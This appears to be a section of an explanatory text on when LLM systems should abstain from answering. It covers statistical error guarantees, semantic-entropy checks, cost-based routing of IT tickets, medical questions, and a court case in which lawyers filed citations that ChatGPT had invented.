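A hospital may want a guarantee, such as that at most 5% of the answers it receives will be wrong, rather than to assign a monetary cost to errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) builds such a guarantee using semantic entropy with ten samples.

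The developer grades the model's answers to a set of held-out questions. For each possible threshold, the program counts the answers that would get through, *n*, and finds the share of them that are wrong, *R̂*. That share could be low by luck, so the program adds a margin. The simpler of two versions uses Hoeffding's inequality:

upper bound = *R̂* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*)),

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The program picks the loosest threshold whose bound stays below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is out of reach.

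Suppose 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and *δ* is 5%. The Hoeffding upper bound on the error rate is 17%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact probabilities for error counts, is 10%. If no accepted answers are wrong, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 answers with Clopper–Pearson and 600 with Hoeffding. A hospital may therefore have to pay for much more grading if it uses the Hoeffding bound.

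With the exact bound and semantic entropy, the results on TriviaQA over 100 random splits of the data were:

| Model | Error rate, no check | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Answered, 5% target | Answered, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16% | 34 | 24% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 4 | 39% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 0 | 62% | 100% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12% | 0 | 67% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 0 | 72% | 94% |
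| Vicuna 7B | 17% | 99 | 30% | 57% |
| Vicuna 13B | 12% | 0 | 57% | 89% |

Lowering the error limit from 10% to 5% means giving up many answers, and it was practically impossible for Vicuna 7B. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models never met the 5% target. The minimum error rate described earlier is one reason a target can be impossible to meet.

The guarantee is more limited than its name suggests, because finding no threshold also satisfies it. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the program will either find no threshold or find one that meets the target. In the only split where the program found a threshold for Vicuna 7B, 5.7% of the accepted answers were wrong. When most attempts fail, a successful one probably reflects luck in which questions were graded, so the user should grade more before trusting the threshold.

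Testing many thresholds also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The proof corrects for this by dividing *δ* by the number of thresholds, so testing 100 thresholds raises the required number of error-free answers from 59 to 149. Dong and Shinnou omitted this correction from their experiments on the grounds that they tested the thresholds in a fixed order. This is valid if testing stops at the first failure, but their published procedure tests every threshold, so the strict guarantee doesn't cover it. The measured error rates still mostly stayed below the targets.

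Answers counted as correct if a sentence encoder rated them at least 0.6 similar to the reference. Hoche and colleagues showed that such an encoder can miss a change in the key fact. An error rate of 16% on TriviaQA is suspiciously low for a model with 3 billion parameters, and a lenient grader would explain it. A guarantee based on such grades limits only the errors that the encoder detects, and those it misses can still hurt users.

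The biggest assumption is exchangeability, which means that the graded questions and the future ones can be treated as random draws from the same pool, and that the model stays the same. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers are to routine questions, with 3% of them wrong, and 10% are to hard ones, with 23% wrong. Overall, 5% are wrong and the system passes. If hard questions grow to 30% of the accepted answers, the error rate rises to 9%, even with the same model and threshold. A new kind of patient or an unannounced update by the provider can also raise the error rate. Even before any such change, 23% of the accepted answers to hard questions were wrong, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average.

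Conformal prediction, the best-known family of such methods, makes the same assumption, but its guarantee usually covers sets of answers rather than single ones. To build a set, the program scores how badly each candidate answer fits, finds the cut-off that would have kept 90% of the right answers on the graded questions, and returns every candidate that scores below it. Even a guarantee that at most 5% of all questions will get a wrong answer can be weak, because if the system answers only one question in five, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

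Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, adapted the conformal approach to decide whether a system should answer at all, and tried to make it notice a wrong consensus. Their example is again the capital of Australia. Nine of ten samples name Sydney and one names Canberra, which gives an entropy score *u* of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cut-off is 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney". Their method raises the score when the clusters look fragile, for instance because the main one is small or loosely packed:

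*û* = *λu* / (1 + (*λ* − 1)*u*).

Here *λ* is at least 1 and grows with fragility. A *λ* of about 1.3 raises 0.55 to 0.62, and the system abstains. But if the answer is "Sydney" in all ten samples, *u* is zero and the formula gives zero for any *λ*, so the method can catch a wrong answer when nearly all samples agree on it, but not when all of them do.

### Routing support tickets

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, assigned illustrative costs to routing 47,837 real IT support tickets, each to one of eight queues. A correct routing costs 0, handing the ticket to a person costs 1, and a wrong routing costs 5 because someone still has to sort the ticket after a delay.

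The best demonstration used a logistic regression rather than a language model. The regression, which classified tickets by the words and word pairs they contained, routed 15.3% of the test tickets wrongly, at an average cost of 0.763. When every ticket with a confidence below 0.60 was sent to a person instead, wrong routings fell to 3.5% and the average cost fell to 0.472. These figures imply that people received about 30% of the tickets, and that the regression would have routed about 60% of those correctly. As in the worked example, false alarms accounted for most of the cost of the check, but the check was still worthwhile.

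Under the cost rule, the program should route a ticket only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. But the best confidence threshold on the graded tickets was 0.60, and a threshold of 0.80 would have cost 16% more. The regression was underconfident, so a score of 0.60 probably meant about an 80% chance of being right. A developer who applied the 0.80 threshold to the raw score would have lost part of the saving.

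The four prompted language models did badly. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, routed 48% of a sample of 1,000 tickets correctly, while a small language model trained on the task routed 88% correctly. The comparison is uneven because the trained models learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the prompted ones were given the queue names and at most 24 examples. When given examples, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%. Recalibration lowered its confidence to 48% on every ticket, which is close to its actual accuracy but doesn't help distinguish correct routings from incorrect ones.

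With calibrated scores and the 80% rule, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt abstained on every ticket, and the eighth routed 19 of 1,000. The rule worked, because it showed that these set-ups weren't worth using. Agreement among the eight was a better signal than any model's stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.77, but it requires running all eight. Gupta writes that abstention "does not repair a weak classifier", and a semantic entropy check doesn't repair a weak language model either.

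### Medicine

Medicine is the standard example of a field where checking should be worthwhile, but most of the evidence comes from exam and research questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reported AUROCs for BioASQ and MedicalQA. Under the bell-curve assumption, they imply that a system that withheld a fifth of its right answers would catch about 56% of the wrong ones on BioASQ and 46% on MedicalQA. None of these tests tracked clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes.

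A clinic would need another way to catch the errors that resampling misses. Lei and colleagues mention a wrong dose that causes an overdose or delays urgent treatment. Checking the dose against a table of permitted doses can catch such an error even if the model repeats it every time. Resampling is more useful for questions that no such table covers, such as how two rare conditions interact, but it helps less if the patient leaves out important details.

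Karimi and colleagues suggest mental health support as a use that would justify the extra computation, but it is an odd choice for a method based on disagreement between answers. There are many good ways to answer someone in distress, so the score could be high when nothing is wrong. A reply might also do harm through its tone or what it leaves out. The method is much better suited to catching a false statement about the dose of an antidepressant than to checking the conversation around it.

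### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had checked whether one of the cases was real, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, and the reply was yes. In 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The theory that models invent answers about facts they have seen only once does not easily explain made-up references. Most titles appear many times in the training text because authors publicise their work, yet Kalai and colleagues note that models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest the reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

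Resampling doesn't suit citations well. If a lawyer asks for a precedent and several cases support the point, the model may name a different real case each time, so the entropy will be high even when every answer is correct. The model may also repeat an invented case, which keeps the entropy low despite the error. A developer could avoid the high entropy from valid alternatives by asking separately for the court, year and parties of one particular case, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the claims in biographies. But this requires more model calls and gives only an estimate, while one search in a legal database can settle whether the citation is right.

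Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists, however confident the model was. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and a clerk takes two minutes to look up each one, at $60 an hour, so the check costs $60. If an invented case would bring a $5,000 fine, the check is worth its cost when the chance that the brief contains one is above 1.2%, without counting the harm to the client.

Looking up a cited case proves only that the case exists. The decision may be the opposite of what the brief claims, or a later court may have overruled it, so a lawyer still has to read every cited decision. Resampling could help the lawyer choose which to read first, since a model that describes the same ruling differently each time is probably unreliable about it.

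### Whether people heed a warning

A system can show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it, but there is little evidence on how people respond to such warnings. Kalai and colleagues say in passing that withholding these answers may be better, particularly for users who ignore low-confidence warnings. They didn't measure how people respond to an uncertainty score.

In the earlier example, the check flags 240 of 1,000 answers, and 180 of those flagged are right and 60 wrong. Suppose an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Showing all 240 without comment is then worth 180 − 540, or −360, and withholding them is worth 0. Adding a warning that leads half of readers to discard the answers brings the total to −180. However many readers heed such a warning, the total is never better than the better of showing and withholding, because it always falls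 between the two.

A warning can work better than either withholding the answer or giving it without a warning only if people check the answer. If checking takes no time, effort or money, a warning is better than withholding once more than two thirds of people check, keep the right answers and drop the wrong ones. Lawyers with a database open might well do this, especially if the warning names the citation to look up. A worried patient at night probably won't, so the system should withhold the answer and say where to get a reliable one.
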